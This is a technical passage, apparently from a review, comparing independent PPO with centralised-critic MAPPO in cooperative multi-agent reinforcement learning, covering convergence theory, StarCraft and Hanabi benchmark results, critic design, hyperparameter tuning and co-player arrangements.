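where $\Delta_0$ is the initial distance from the best possible return, and $R$ and $G$ are constants of the problem. More steps per batch reduce the first term but increase the second. Going from 2 steps to 16, as between the corridor and 10m_vs_11m settings, divides the first term by 8 and multiplies the second by 155. The result concerns how close learning comes to a rest point, so individual updates may still make the policy worse.

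*A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (Su, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) adds a critic that learns at the same time as the policy. Its proof assumes a separate limit on KL divergence at every step, because clipping alone doesn't provide one. The proof also assumes the critic can represent the true values, and it doesn't cover unrestricted neural networks.

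Both proofs assume that the rewards and transition probabilities stay fixed while the agent learns. An IPPO agent's co-players break that assumption in every round, so neither result applies directly to IPPO.

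## How well does independent PPO do on cooperative tasks, and when does a central critic help?

No theorem guarantees that an IPPO update improves a team's return, so the case for using IPPO on cooperative tasks is empirical. On the older benchmarks, carefully tuned IPPO scores about as well as MAPPO and usually better than the main value-based methods. The central critic helped most clearly in the largest teams on those benchmarks. Since 2025, some comparisons have favored a central critic and others have favored IPPO.

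### StarCraft battles and Hanabi

SMAC has 23 maps, with teams of 2 to 27 units. Each agent observes only what is within its unit's sight radius. The usual score is the share of test battles the team wins. Many map names list the units, so 27m_vs_30m is a battle of 27 marines against 30.

In Hanabi, two to five players work together to stack cards in ascending order, for a maximum score of 25. Players can't see their own cards and learn about them only from a limited supply of hints and the other players' actions. Researchers usually report self-play scores, which can be high even when agents play poorly with unfamiliar partners.

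### Why two studies disagreed about the same map

On the SMAC map corridor, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2020) reported that IPPO won 80% of its battles and MAPPO won none. Yu and colleagues (2021) reported 98% for IPPO and between 98% and 100% for two versions of MAPPO. The table compares the two papers' median win rates, using the better of Yu and colleagues' two MAPPO versions.

| Map | IPPO, 2020 | MAPPO, 2020 | IPPO, 2021 | MAPPO, 2021 |
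|---|---|---|---|---|
| corridor | 80% | 0% | 98% | 100% |
| 6h_vs_8z | 60% | 9% | 84% | 88% |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 90% | 80% | 83% | 84% |
| 3m | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Both studies allowed about 10 million time steps, so training length doesn't explain the difference. One reason is that the 2020 comparison used two research groups' programs. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tuned and ran IPPO themselves but took the MAPPO scores from another paper. This can't fully explain the difference, because a central critic in their own program also did substantially worse than the local critics on several hard maps.

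Their central critic received the full state of the game in place of the agent's local observation. Yu and colleagues found that this choice matters:

| Critic's input | Result on SMAC |
|---|---|
| The agent's local observation (IPPO) | Strong on all but one map |
| All agents' observations joined together | Ineffective, especially in large teams |
| The game's global state | Weaker on the harder maps |
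| Global state plus the agent's own observation | Strong |
| The same, without duplicated information | Strong, and better still on several maps |

The global state describes every unit but leaves out facts specific to each agent, such as its ID, its available actions and its distances to other units. Yu and colleagues think this missing information explains the weaker results.

Dead units cause another problem for a central critic. When a unit dies, the battle goes on and its agent still shares in the team's reward. The dead unit's local observation becomes a row of zeros plus its identity number, so an IPPO critic receives the same input at every later time step. A central critic keeps receiving changing information about the battle, while the features specific to the dead agent go blank. These inputs make up only about 20% of the data on most maps and look unlike the rest, so the critic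 probably predicts returns poorly from them. Yu and colleagues replaced them with the zeros and identity number that an IPPO critic already receives, which raised MAPPO's win rates significantly and reduced the critic's error on the vast majority of maps.

Tuning also matters. Yu and colleagues chose the number of epochs, the clipping range and the type of network separately for each map. MAPPO did particularly badly on corridor with 15 epochs instead of 5 or 10. IPPO's rise from 80% to 98% suggests that the program and its settings can add almost 20 points even when the critic stays local. Neither study took the setup that scored 0% and changed one thing at a time, so it isn't known how much of MAPPO's recovery came from better inputs and how much from tuning.

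### The original StarCraft maps are nearly saturated

Yu and colleagues found that IPPO came within 4 percentage points of the better MAPPO version's win rate on 22 of the 23 maps. The exception was 27m_vs_30m, the map with the largest team, where MAPPO won 94% of battles and IPPO won 70%. IPPO won at least 96% of battles on 17 maps, so a central critic, or any other improvement, could show little benefit there.

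IPPO also did well against QMix, a widely used value-based method. In QMix, each agent learns values for its own actions, and another network combines them into a value for the team. This network can use the global state, but a higher value for one agent's action can never lower the team's value, so each agent can pick its own highest-valued action. IPPO had a higher median win rate than QMix on 19 maps, tied on two, and trailed by at most 2.3 points on the other two. The largest gap was on 6h_vs_8z, where IPPO won 84% and QMix 9%.

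The gap between PPO and QMix was even larger in six football exercises, where IPPO and MAPPO are equivalent. PPO succeeded in 66% to 95% of attempts, and QMix in 3% to 16%.

The methods may not have been tuned equally. Yu and colleagues write that they searched equally large sets of settings for PPO and QMix, but the values they list for SMAC give 1,728 combinations for MAPPO and at most 144 for QMix. They presumably didn't try every combination, but they had many more options for PPO. They list a search for MAPPO but no separate one for IPPO, so IPPO may have had a slight disadvantage. All of these SMAC scores come from agents that shared networks.

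### Five-player Hanabi favours the central critic

In Hanabi, Yu and colleagues' central critic could use the agent's own cards, which the agent and a local critic never see. The table gives average self-play scores. VDN is a simpler relative of QMix that adds up the agents' values. Its scores come from an earlier paper.

| Players | IPPO | MAPPO | MAPPO's lead over IPPO | VDN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
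| 2 | 24.00 | 23.89 | −0.11 | 23.83 |
| 3 | 23.25 | 23.77 | 0.52 | 23.71 |
| 4 | 22.52 | 23.57 | 1.05 | 23.03 |
| 5 | 20.75 | 23.04 | 2.29 | 21.28 |

With two players, MAPPO, IPPO and VDN all score about 24 out of 25. MAPPO's lead grows with each additional player, and IPPO also falls behind VDN.

A likely reason for this trend is that in larger games more co-players act between a player's turns, so a local critic has to average over more unseen behaviour, all of it changing during training. Yu and colleagues did not test this explanation. The number of hidden cards can't explain the trend, because under Hanabi's rules each player holds five cards in games of two or three and only four in larger games.

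With five players, the best single runs were much closer than the averages, at 23.16 for MAPPO and 22.54 for IPPO. So IPPO can learn to play the five-player game fairly well, but less reliably than MAPPO. The averages cover as few as three runs. Yu and colleagues list Hanabi settings only for MAPPO in the two-player game, so part of the five-player gap could also come from settings that suited IPPO less well.

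### What a central critic changes in theory

One might expect a critic that receives everyone's observations to teach agents to coordinate better. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* proves that it doesn't, on average, if the critics are accurate. Write $h_i$ for agent $i$'s history of observations and actions, and $h$ for the histories of all agents. The correct local value of an action is then the average of the correct central values over everything that agent $i$ can't observe:

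$$Q_i(h_i,a_i) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,Q(h,a)\mid h_i,a_i\,\big]$$

Agent $i$'s policy depends only on $h_i$. When a central critic trains that policy, the gradient averages the central critic's values over all the situations that look the same to the agent. A local critic learns this average directly, so both critics give the same expected update.

A central critic can't prevent relative overgeneralisation in independent policies. In 50 runs of the climbing game with each type of critic, both types led to a suboptimal joint action, while a single controller that chose both agents' actions always found the best one.

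Sun and colleagues also argue that IPPO and MAPPO optimise essentially the same objective. They assume that both critics have converged, meaning their value estimates are correct for the current policies. In an actual run, the policies change every round, usually before either critic has converged.

Lyu and colleagues describe the choice between a local and a central critic as a bias-variance tradeoff. A local critic's values go out of date when a partner's policy changes. A central critic that takes the partner's action as an input has less to relearn. For example, cereal with milk earns 3 no matter how often the partner picks milk. But a central critic's values also vary with things the agent can't observe, which makes the agent's policy updates noisier.

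In a small game, for example, two agents each see a random bit and guess the other's. The team gets 10 if both are right, −10 if both are wrong and 0 otherwise. An accurate local critic assigns every action the value 0. An accurate central critic assigns 10, −10 or 0 depending on the bits and actions, with a variance of 50, even though neither agent's choice changes the expected reward.

The theorem about noise covers critics that score actions. PPO's critic predicts the return before the agent acts, and PPO subtracts this prediction from the rewards that follow. Giving this critic extra information can therefore reduce the noise. Suppose an episode lasts one step, action A earns 1, action B earns 0, and the agent picks each half the time. A hidden card then adds or subtracts 5, whichever action the agent took.

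| Signal for updating action A | Local critic | Central critic that receives the card |
|---|---|---|
| Learned value of the action | 1 | 6 or −4 |
| PPO's advantage: reward minus prediction | 5.5 or −4.5 | 0.5 |

The central critic adds the card's noise to the update when it uses learned action values, but removes that noise with PPO, because the critic's prediction already includes the card's effect. Something similar may help MAPPO in Hanabi, where an agent's unseen cards affect the score whatever it does next, but that wouldn't explain why MAPPO had no advantage with two players.

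### A critic that receives only the state can mislead

The result about equal updates requires a central critic that receives the agents' histories. Many central critics receive only the current state, and their values can be wrong on average. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with Dec-Tiger, a game in which two agents face two doors, one of which hides a tiger. The team loses 2 for each round of listening, and each agent hears the correct side with 85% probability. Opening a door ends the game. The team gains 20 if both agents open the safe door, loses 50 if both open the tiger's door, and loses 100 if they open different doors.

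If both agents listen twice and then open whichever door seems safer, their average undiscounted return is −16.175. Listening accounts for −4 of this. Opening accounts for the other −12.175, because the agents open different doors about a quarter of the time.

A critic that receives only the tiger's position has no information about how many times the agents have already listened. Under this policy they listen in two out of every three steps, so the critic predicts the average value when they listen again with probability 2/3 after each round. This gives an average of three rounds of listening instead of two, and a value of −18.175.

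The error grows once the agents have gathered evidence about where the tiger is. If both have heard it on the left twice, listening once more and then opening the right-hand door is worth about 18. The state-only critic's estimate for listening is still −18.175, because the state, which is the tiger's position, hasn't changed.

The paper proves that such errors can also bias the policy gradient, and recommends a critic that receives both the state and the histories. This removes the bias, and it often did well in the paper's experiments even though its updates are the noisiest in theory. The better central inputs on SMAC are close to this design, since they add the agent's own observation to the global state. The 2020 critic, which received only the full state, is closer to the kind that can bias the gradient, although the experiments don't show that this bias caused its poor results.

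On most of the popular benchmarks in the paper, the type of critic made no significant difference. According to the paper, this is partly because agents in many of these benchmarks can observe so much that the bias doesn't matter.

### Harder benchmarks and newer comparisons

SMAC was an easier test than it seemed. In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) report that the designers of its successor, SMACv2, found many of the original maps solvable without local observations. SMACv2 randomises its battles to prevent this. *MARPO* (2025) adds that SMAC's small range of opponents often leads to overfitting, and also uses SMAC-Hard, a version whose opponents follow a mix of scripts and switch strategies at random.

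High scores on the original maps also depend on frequent rewards. *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (2025) trained agents with a sparse reward, and IPPO did not win a single battle on 3m, a map where it normally wins every battle. In SMACv2 battles with five agents, MAPPO did better than the paper's own method, which did better than IPPO. It is unclear how far behind IPPO was, because the paper describes IPPO's win rate on SMACv2 as effectively zero in one place and non-trivial in another.

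Some recent papers still rely on the older results. *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes IPPO as competitive with MAPPO across different environments, but cites only studies from 2020 and 2021 to support this claim.

JaxMARL, a software library that runs both environments and training on graphics processors, has made broader comparisons practical. Its SMAX battles imitate SMAC without using StarCraft, so SMAX and SMAC scores are not interchangeable. Tessera and colleagues trained IPPO and MAPPO on 37 scenarios, including SMAX, Hanabi and the cooking game Overcooked. Their comparison is one of the more careful ones because they tuned the settings for each scenario, ran ten seeds and gave every agent its own networks.

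Tessera and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether these benchmarks require agents to deal with hidden information. They trained policies with and without memory, and memory improved the score in only 16 of the 37 scenarios, including all 12 SMAX maps but none of the 16 Overcooked layouts. Memory didn't significantly help in Hanabi either, which they attribute to the algorithms' failure to use it well. A benchmark is a weak test of a central critic when agents can play well using only their current observations, because the critic's main purpose is to add information those observations lack.

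Two other studies reached different results. In the battle simulator *TABX* (2026), IPPO and MAPPO both did well in most scenarios, and IPPO beat MAPPO in three of them. *CoRe-MARL* (2026) trained agents to redistribute resources fairly across a network of centres. Over the last 100 training episodes, MAPPO's average reward was −5.68 and IPPO's was −17.81. The difference in service was smaller. In the final evaluation, MAPPO provided 11% more service than IPPO overall and 31% more at the worst-served centre.

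### How far are the agents from the best possible team?

*The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* measures how much IPPO and MAPPO both lose by having agents act separately, which comparing the two doesn't show. It uses maintenance problems small enough for a conventional planning algorithm to find a nearly optimal central plan. Four agents each look after one deteriorating component and decide when to inspect or repair it. The system works as long as at least $k$ of the four components do. The table shows how much the cost of the best of ten runs exceeded the planner's cost.

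| Working components needed | Planner's cost | IPPO | MAPPO | QMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 747.5 | +0.2% | +0.1% | 0.0% |
| 3 | 303.9 | +2.2% | +2.1% | +1.7% |
| 2 | 138.6 | +5.3% | +6.8% | +4.1% |
| 1 | 50.4 | +8.6% | +7.4% | +12.5% |

Across the decentralised methods in the study, the average loss rose from 0.3% when the system needed every component to 10.3% when it needed only one. A single learner that controlled all four components came within 0.8% of the planner in the second case, so most of the 10.3% loss probably comes from the agents' difficulty in coordinating.

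When the system needs every component, each agent should simply keep its own in good repair. When one component is enough, the agents have to settle on who will do the work. Suppose two components have both failed and either repair would save the system. If agent 1's repair costs $c_1$, a system failure costs $c_f$ and the partner repairs with probability $q$, then agent 1's repair saves the team on average

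$$(1-q)\,c_f - c_1$$

Repairing is worthwhile only while $q$ is below $1-c_1/c_f$, so an IPPO agent can stop repairing once its partner repairs reliably. VDN must give agent 1's repair the same value whatever the partner does. If its data contain all combinations of actions equally often, that value reflects $q=0.5$, so both agents repair and the team pays for two repairs. The paper argues that QMix has the same weakness. This might explain why QMix did worst of the three in the last row, but it did better than both PPO methods when the system needed two components.

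The central critic made little difference here. MAPPO's best run was slightly cheaper than IPPO's on the system that needs only one component, but its results varied more from run to run. The study tuned every method on the system that needs three components and reused those settings for the others, so unsuitable settings may explain some of the loss on those systems. The comparison between IPPO and MAPPO is fairly even, since both trained for 20 million steps. The comparison with QMix is uneven because QMix trained for only 2.5 million steps. The PPO methods trained for longer because PPO needs new data for every update.

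## Which hyperparameters matter most, and why?

In cooperative tasks, the hyperparameters with the largest measured effects are the number of epochs, the number of minibatches and the batch size, which control how much PPO trains on each batch. Yu and colleagues found that a poor choice of any of these could stop MAPPO from learning a good policy on hard StarCraft maps. They suggested that some of these effects occur because co-players keep changing, but they did not test this, and a single agent can run into the same problems.

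Most of the evidence comes from algorithms other than IPPO. Yu and colleagues ran all their tests of individual settings with MAPPO, and their agents shared networks in every task but one. In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) gave each agent its own networks by default, but all three of their algorithms, including MAPPO and HAPPO, use a central critic. They trained teams on 18 simulated tasks involving robot hands, drone swarms, traffic and power grids, and changed one setting at a time. They scored each team under normal conditions, under disturbances such as sensor noise, and while it recovered from a disturbance.

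In 9 of the 18 tasks that Li and colleagues studied, hyperparameters affected the results more than the choice of algorithm did. Their significance tests appear to count every combination of task, algorithm and score as a separate observation (18 × 3 × 3 = 162). The three scores come from the same trained agents, so the very small p-values make the findings look more certain than they are. The study kept the number of epochs and the clipping range fixed, so it can't show how much either one matters.

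### Epochs and minibatches

The number of gradient steps per batch is the number of epochs times the number of minibatches. With more steps, an agent learns more from the same experience, but its policy also moves further from the one that collected that experience.

In single-agent control tasks, people commonly use 32 or 64 minibatches and tens of epochs. Yu and colleagues found that MAPPO needed far fewer of both. On StarCraft, it did well with 5 or 10 epochs but consistently learned a worse policy with 15, especially on the very hard maps MMM2 and corridor. Using a single minibatch, which means not splitting the batch, gave the best result on 22 of 23 maps. With four minibatches, MAPPO solved none of the maps selected for the comparison.

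More training epochs worked better on easier tasks than on harder ones. In two simple tasks with agents moving around a small two-dimensional world, every setting reached the same final score, and 15 epochs reached it faster. In Spread, a harder task in the same world where agents must cover all the landmarks, fewer epochs and a single minibatch worked best. The final StarCraft settings use 15 epochs on 12 of the 22 maps listed, 10 epochs on 3 maps and 5 epochs on 7.

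The minibatch comparison doesn't show why four minibatches did worse than one, because it changes two things at once. Four minibatches give four times as many gradient steps, and each step averages over a quarter of the data, so its gradient is noisier.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues used a single epoch on 12 of their 17 StarCraft maps and four on the rest. They also collected smaller batches and therefore updated more often, so their settings were less cautious than the low epoch counts make them look. The table compares their settings with those of Yu and colleagues and two papers from 2026.

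| Settings | Time steps per batch | Epochs × minibatches | Gradient steps per 1,000 time steps | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO on corridor, 2020 | 1,024 | 1 × 2 | 2.0 | 0.0001 |
| MAPPO on corridor, 2021 | 3,200 | 5 × 1 | 1.6 | 0.0005 |
| IPPO in *Graph-SND* | 4,096 | 4 × 8 | 7.8 | 0.0003 |
| PPO in *Fluid-Agent Reinforcement Learning* | 20,480 | 5 × 20 | 4.9 | 0.0001 |

On corridor, IPPO with one epoch took slightly more gradient steps per unit of experience than MAPPO with five. But IPPO's learning rate was a fifth of MAPPO's, so its policy probably changed more slowly overall. The number of epochs is therefore hard to interpret without the batch size, the number of minibatches and the learning rate.

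The 2026 papers made more updates on each batch of data. *Graph-SND* (2026), which measures how differently the agents in a team behave, kept the same settings for teams of 4 to 100 agents. The table assumes that each agent's 4,096 samples form eight minibatches of 512. *Fluid-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used 20 minibatches in a predator–prey game, but its batches were so large that each minibatch still covered 1,024 time steps. Its hyperparameter search did not include the number of epochs or minibatches, so the paper offers no evidence that 20 minibatches work better than one.

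### Changing co-players or ordinary overfitting?

Yu and colleagues proposed that fewer epochs help because they limit how far the agents' policies change in each update. Extra epochs reuse the same batch of data. As *Can Learned Optimization Make Reinforcement Learning Less Difficult?* (2024) explains, PPO solves a stationary problem while it trains on one batch, and the problem changes only between batches. If extra epochs hurt because of non-stationarity, the harm therefore comes in the next round, when every agent faces co-players whose policies have moved further from the ones it trained against.

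But a single agent can also train too long on one batch and learn chance patterns in that sample. *No Representation, No Trust* (2024), a study of single-agent PPO, notes that more epochs can make an agent overfit to earlier experience.

Liu and Liu's results suggest that the problem can occur without separately learning co-players, since a single network controlled their whole team. The table gives its final win rates on MMM2.

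| Epochs | Range 0.05 | Range 0.1 | Range 0.15 | Range 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90.0% | 85.3% | 88.1% | 73.1% |
| 10 | 93.4% | 94.1% | 92.2% | 91.3% |
| 15 | 96.9% | 92.8% | 90.6% | 88.1% |

Ten epochs beat five at every clipping range, but 15 beat 10 only at the smallest range. Liu and Liu attribute the crash they saw with more than 15 epochs to overfitting on old data. Still, with 15 epochs, their network won at least 88% of battles on a map where 15 epochs were particularly bad for MAPPO. That would also fit the non-stationarity explanation, although the two methods differ in many other ways.

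Hu and colleagues suggest a third possibility, which is that an agent can overfit to whatever its co-players happened to do in the batch, even if those co-players never learn. When the researchers mixed random noise into the advantages, MAPPO's average win rate on nine hard maps rose from 64.9% to 93.2%. The improvement suggests that overfitting was a problem, but it doesn't show which kind.

The number of epochs that Yu and colleagues chose follows the difficulty of the map more closely than the size of the team. They used 5 epochs on 2c_vs_64zg, which has two agents, and 10 on 25m, which has 25. If co-players' learning were the main reason to use fewer epochs, larger teams should generally need fewer. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, since a few agents that depend heavily on one another may disturb each other more than many that don't.

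A direct test would save every agent's policy before and after each update, then play fresh episodes with different combinations of old and new policies:

- Give one agent its new policy while its co-players keep their old ones. If this agent's update helps less after 15 epochs than after 5, or makes things worse, it has overfitted to the batch.
- Give all the agents their new policies. If each update helps on its own but the team does worse when all of them apply together, the simultaneous changes are to blame.

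A longer experiment would train one agent with partners whose networks stay frozen. If 15 epochs still did harm, changes in the partners' policies couldn't be the cause. Making the frozen partners deterministic would also remove the random variation that Hu and colleagues describe.

### Clipping range

Yu and colleagues compared clipping ranges from 0.05 to 0.5. A range of 0.05 slowed learning on several maps, but the final results were consistently high and varied less between runs. Ranges of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 often gave worse results, so they recommend staying below 0.2. However, their final settings use 0.2 on 19 of the 22 StarCraft maps listed and 0.05 on the other three. The evidence is therefore stronger against values well above 0.2 than against 0.2 itself.

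Yu and colleagues again proposed non-stationarity as the explanation. But a clipping range of 0.3 also did worse than 0.2 in the single-agent robotics tests in the paper that introduced PPO, and 0.2 gave the lowest win rate in each row of Liu and Liu's table. Yu and colleagues used the same range to clip the policy and the critic, so their comparison can't separate the effect of clipping the policy from that of clipping the critic.

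In theory, a larger team may need a smaller clipping range, but the theory doesn't give a usable value. *Graph-SND* used 0.2 even with 100 agents.

### Batch size

A larger batch gives a less noisy gradient. In nearly all their StarCraft and football tests, Yu and colleagues found a critical batch size below which final performance was poor. Increasing the batch beyond that size often brought no further improvement and sometimes meant the agents needed more total experience to reach a good win rate.

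The other agents' random actions cause part of the noise, and would do so even if those agents stopped learning, so the need for large batches is not evidence of non-stationarity.

Parameter sharing makes published batch sizes misleading for agents with separate networks. A StarCraft batch in Yu and colleagues' experiments covered 3,200 time steps. If ten agents share networks, that gives 32,000 samples to train one policy. If each agent has its own policy, each trains on only 3,200. The 32,000 samples aren't ten times as informative as 3,200, because teammates in the same battle see related events and receive the same reward. Still, a batch that is large enough for a shared network may be too small for separate ones. The simplest way to collect more samples per batch is to run more copies of the environment in parallel.

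### Learning rates for the policy and the critic

Yu and colleagues tried learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.001 and settled on 0.0005 for every StarCraft map they list. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues used 0.0001 on 15 of their 17 maps. Li and colleagues tried a wider range, from 0.00005 to 0.005, and found no value that was best across tasks.

Li and colleagues found that a higher learning rate for the critic than for the policy often improved all three of their scores. Their default was 0.0005 for both, and the alternatives were ten times larger or smaller. The usual explanation, from actor-critic theory, is that a fast critic can nearly catch up with the current policies before they change much. This matters for a single agent too. It could matter more with several learners, since every co-player's update adds to the critic's lag, but they did not compare learning co-players with frozen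 ones.

Lowering the learning rate over time should also reduce the changes that co-players face late in training, but none of these studies tested this on its own. Liu and Liu lowered the rate on every map, while Schroeder de Witt and colleagues kept it constant.

### Different learning rates for different agents

Agents could also take turns learning quickly. *Dealing With Non-stationarity in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nekoei, Badrinaaraayanan and colleagues, 2023) motivates this with a small estimation task. Three agents each receive a noisy measurement of the same hidden number, multiply it by a factor of their own (the gain), and report the result. The team's score depends on how close the average report is to the hidden number. The best gain for every agent is $6/7$, or about 0.86.

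If all gains start at 0, each agent's best reply is a gain of 2, because it has to make up for two teammates that contribute nothing. When all three switch at once, the average report is far too large. In general, agent 1's best reply is

$$K_1 = 2 - \tfrac{2}{3}(K_2 + K_3)$$

and the same rule applies to the others. The table follows three ways of updating the gains.

| Round | All switch at once | One agent at a time (agents 1, 2, 3) | All move halfway at once |
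|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00, 0.67, 0.22 | 1.00 |
| 2 | −0.67 | 1.41, 0.91, 0.45 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 2.89 | 1.09, 0.97, 0.63 | 0.86 |

The simultaneous updates swing ever more widely, while updating one agent at a time converges. Nekoei and colleagues present only the first two methods. The last column shows that simultaneous updates also converge if each agent moves only part of the way, as it would with a lower learning rate. In this task, any fraction below $6/7$ works.

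Multi-timescale PPO is a compromise between simultaneous and sequential learning. One agent learns at one rate while all the others learn at a second rate, and the agents regularly rotate these roles. In tests on 12 cooperative tasks, with separate networks for every agent, it raised the mean score from IPPO's 0.534 to 0.599 and the median from 0.578 to 0.714, on a scale from 0 to 1. It did at least as well as IPPO on every task.

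The multi-timescale method had many more chances than IPPO to find a good setting. On most tasks it could use any of 210 combinations (42 pairs of unequal learning rates and five rotation periods), while IPPO had seven learning rates. The best of 210 noisy results tends to be higher than the best of seven even if the methods are equally good. Nekoei and colleagues partly addressed this by choosing the learning rates on four tasks and reusing them on the others, and their method still did better on most tasks. They also gave both approaches the same budget of 50 trials, but they report that test for Q-learning rather than IPPO. The multi-timescale version of Q-learning did better on 7 of 10 tasks.

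Another problem is that rotation makes each agent's own learning rate go up and down, which might help even with stationary co-players. Raising and lowering all the agents' rates together would test this. The method also requires the agents to agree on a schedule in advance.

### Value normalisation, lambda and the discount factor

The critic's targets can vary greatly in size during training. Value normalisation keeps a running mean and standard deviation of the targets and trains the critic on the standardised values. The program converts the critic's predictions back to the original scale before computing advantages. Yu and colleagues found this essential in Spread, where returns range from below −200 to 0. On several StarCraft maps it raised the final win rate or reduced the variation between runs, and it never hurt performance.

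In contrast, Li and colleagues found that PopArt, a normalisation method that also adjusts the critic's last layer when the scale changes, lowered their scores on average. They suggest that normalisation may be unnecessary when rewards keep a stable scale. Both co-players' learning and an agent's own improvement change the targets, so the usefulness of normalisation is not evidence of non-stationarity.

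At $\gamma=0.99$, the weights on the critic's one-step errors in the advantage estimate add up to about 9 with $\lambda=0.9$, 17 with $\lambda=0.95$ and 100 with $\lambda=1$. The critic's lag behind co-players' changing policies favors a higher $\lambda$, while the noise from their actions favors a lower one.

Most of the studies set lambda, the parameter of generalised advantage estimation (GAE), to 0.95. *Fluid-Agent Reinforcement Learning* compared 0.95 with 0.9 and chose 0.9. Li and colleagues got better results when they turned GAE off, which in common MAPPO programs is equivalent to setting lambda to 1. They suspect that sparse and highly variable rewards made the critic's errors worse. In further tests, GAE helped on simulated robots but made little difference on StarCraft.

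The discount factor changes what the agents are trying to achieve. A reward 50 steps away keeps 61% of its value at $\gamma=0.99$ but only 0.5% at $\gamma=0.9$. A lower discount factor also makes the critic easier to train, because its targets depend less on co-players' later actions. Li and colleagues found no single best discount factor, but lower ones did better in tasks with short episodes. This may be because short episodes have less distant reward to lose, and not because of co-players.

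### The entropy coefficient

The entropy bonus works against premature convergence, in which PPO settles on one action too early. Suppose an agent makes a single choice between two actions, and the better one earns $d$ more on average. With exact gradients and an entropy coefficient of $c_2$, training settles where

$$\frac{\text{probability of the better action}}{\text{probability of the worse action}} = e^{d/c_2}$$

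With $c_2=0.01$ and a difference of 0.02 between the two actions, the agent still picks the worse one 12% of the time. If the difference is 0.1, it almost never does, but raising $c_2$ to 0.1 increases the rate to 27%. The entropy bonus therefore keeps an action in use only if its disadvantage is not much larger than $c_2$.

Exploration has an extra purpose when co-players are learning, because an action that does badly with untrained partners may later become the best one. In the climbing game, however, the entropy bonus would have to be large to help. With a random partner, the action needed for the best result earns ten points less on average than the safe one, so an entropy coefficient of 0.01 would have almost no effect.

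Liu and Liu found that a smaller entropy coefficient made learning faster, but removing the entropy bonus lowered the final win rate. Li and colleagues tried values from 0.0001 to 0.1 and found that more exploration generally improved MAPPO and HAPPO. Values from different papers aren't directly comparable, because implementations scale the rest of the objective differently. Liu and Liu, for example, multiply the policy term by 5 on most maps. The coefficient also affects play with unfamiliar partners and behaviour in social dilemmas, where the best value may differ.

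### Starting values

The table gives suggested starting values for IPPO with separate networks on a cooperative task. They are based on the published settings and some judgement, since none of these studies tested this exact combination. If training is unstable, a larger batch and fewer epochs are the first changes to try, because both address overfitting and fewer epochs also limit how much co-players change between rounds.

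| Setting | Starting value | Sign of trouble | What to change first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epochs | 5 | Returns drop after updates, or many ratios leave the clipping range | Use 2 or 3 epochs; try 10 if learning is stable but slow |
| Minibatches | 1 | With more than one, results vary widely between runs | Merge the minibatches |
| Clipping range | 0.1 | Sudden collapses, or very slow progress | Lower to 0.05 for collapses; raise to 0.2 for slow progress |
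| Batch size | At least 3,200 time steps per agent | Doubling the batch clearly improves the final return | Add parallel environments until the improvement stops |
| Policy learning rate | 0.0003 | The policy changes sharply even with few epochs | Halve it |
| Critic learning rate | 0.001 | The critic's error stays high after co-players change | Lower the policy's rate before raising the critic's |
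| Value normalisation | On | The critic learns more slowly than without it | Turn it off if returns keep a stable scale |
| Lambda | 0.95 | Advantages are noisy, or the critic is persistently wrong | Try 0.9 for noise; try 1 for a poor critic |
| Discount factor | 0.99 | Agents ignore late rewards, or learn poorly in short episodes | Raise it for late rewards; try 0.95 for short episodes |
| Entropy coefficient | 0.01 | Entropy nears zero while returns are poor, or actions stay almost random | Triple it in the first case; divide it by three in the second |

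## What changes when co-players are copies, separate learners or past versions?

The choice of co-players determines which policies an agent learns to deal with and how quickly those policies change. PPO users have four main arrangements to choose from:

| Arrangement | Experience behind each update | How the co-players change |
|---|---|---|
| One shared network | All agents' experience, pooled | All change together at every update |
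| Separate networks learning together | The agent's own experience with its current co-players | Each makes its own update every round |
| Current agent against past versions | The learner's experience with a sample of its stored earlier policies | Each stays frozen, but the mix shifts when the program stores a new version |
| Population | The learner's experience with several different agents | Frozen members never change; learning members change every round |

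Researchers often combine these. A shared network can also train against stored copies of itself, for example.

### One network for every agent

When agents share a policy network, the first gradient step on a batch follows the sum of their individual policy gradients:

$$g = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat{\mathbb{E}}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid o_i)\,\hat A_i\big]$$

With a common reward and accurate advantages, this sum points in the direction that raises the team's return fastest, because it includes the effect of changing the shared weights on every agent's behaviour.

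With individual rewards, each term in the sum covers how an agent's action affects its own reward, but no term covers how that action affects the other copies. The prisoner's dilemma illustrates this. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a suite of social-dilemma environments, uses a version in which two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator loses 1.

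Suppose two copies of one network each cooperate with probability $p$. Each copy's expected reward is $1+2p$, so both would gain if $p$ rose. But each copy earns 2 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so both terms of the pooled gradient lower $p$. The copies learn to defect because each term holds the other copy's behaviour fixed, even though the update changes both copies.

A shared network may also be unable to represent the best team behaviour. Kuba and colleagues prove this with a one-step game for an even number of agents, $n$. Each agent picks 0 or 1. The team earns 1 if everyone in the first half picks one number and everyone in the second half picks the other, and nothing otherwise. Separate policies can earn 1 every time. Identical policies that pick 1 with probability $p$ earn on average

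$$2\,p^{n/2}(1-p)^{n/2}$$

This is highest at $p=0.5$, where it equals $2/2^n$. Two agents can therefore earn at most 0.5, four agents 0.125, and ten agents about 0.002.

In the two-agent version, sharing a network also changes how the agents learn. If the agents pick 1 with probabilities $p$ and $q$, the expected reward is $p(1-q)+q(1-p)$. The exact gradient is zero when both probabilities are 0.5. With separate networks, a small difference between the agents grows. If $q$ falls slightly, the first agent does better by picking 1 more often, which pushes $q$ down further. A shared network can't develop such a difference, so it stays at 0.5.

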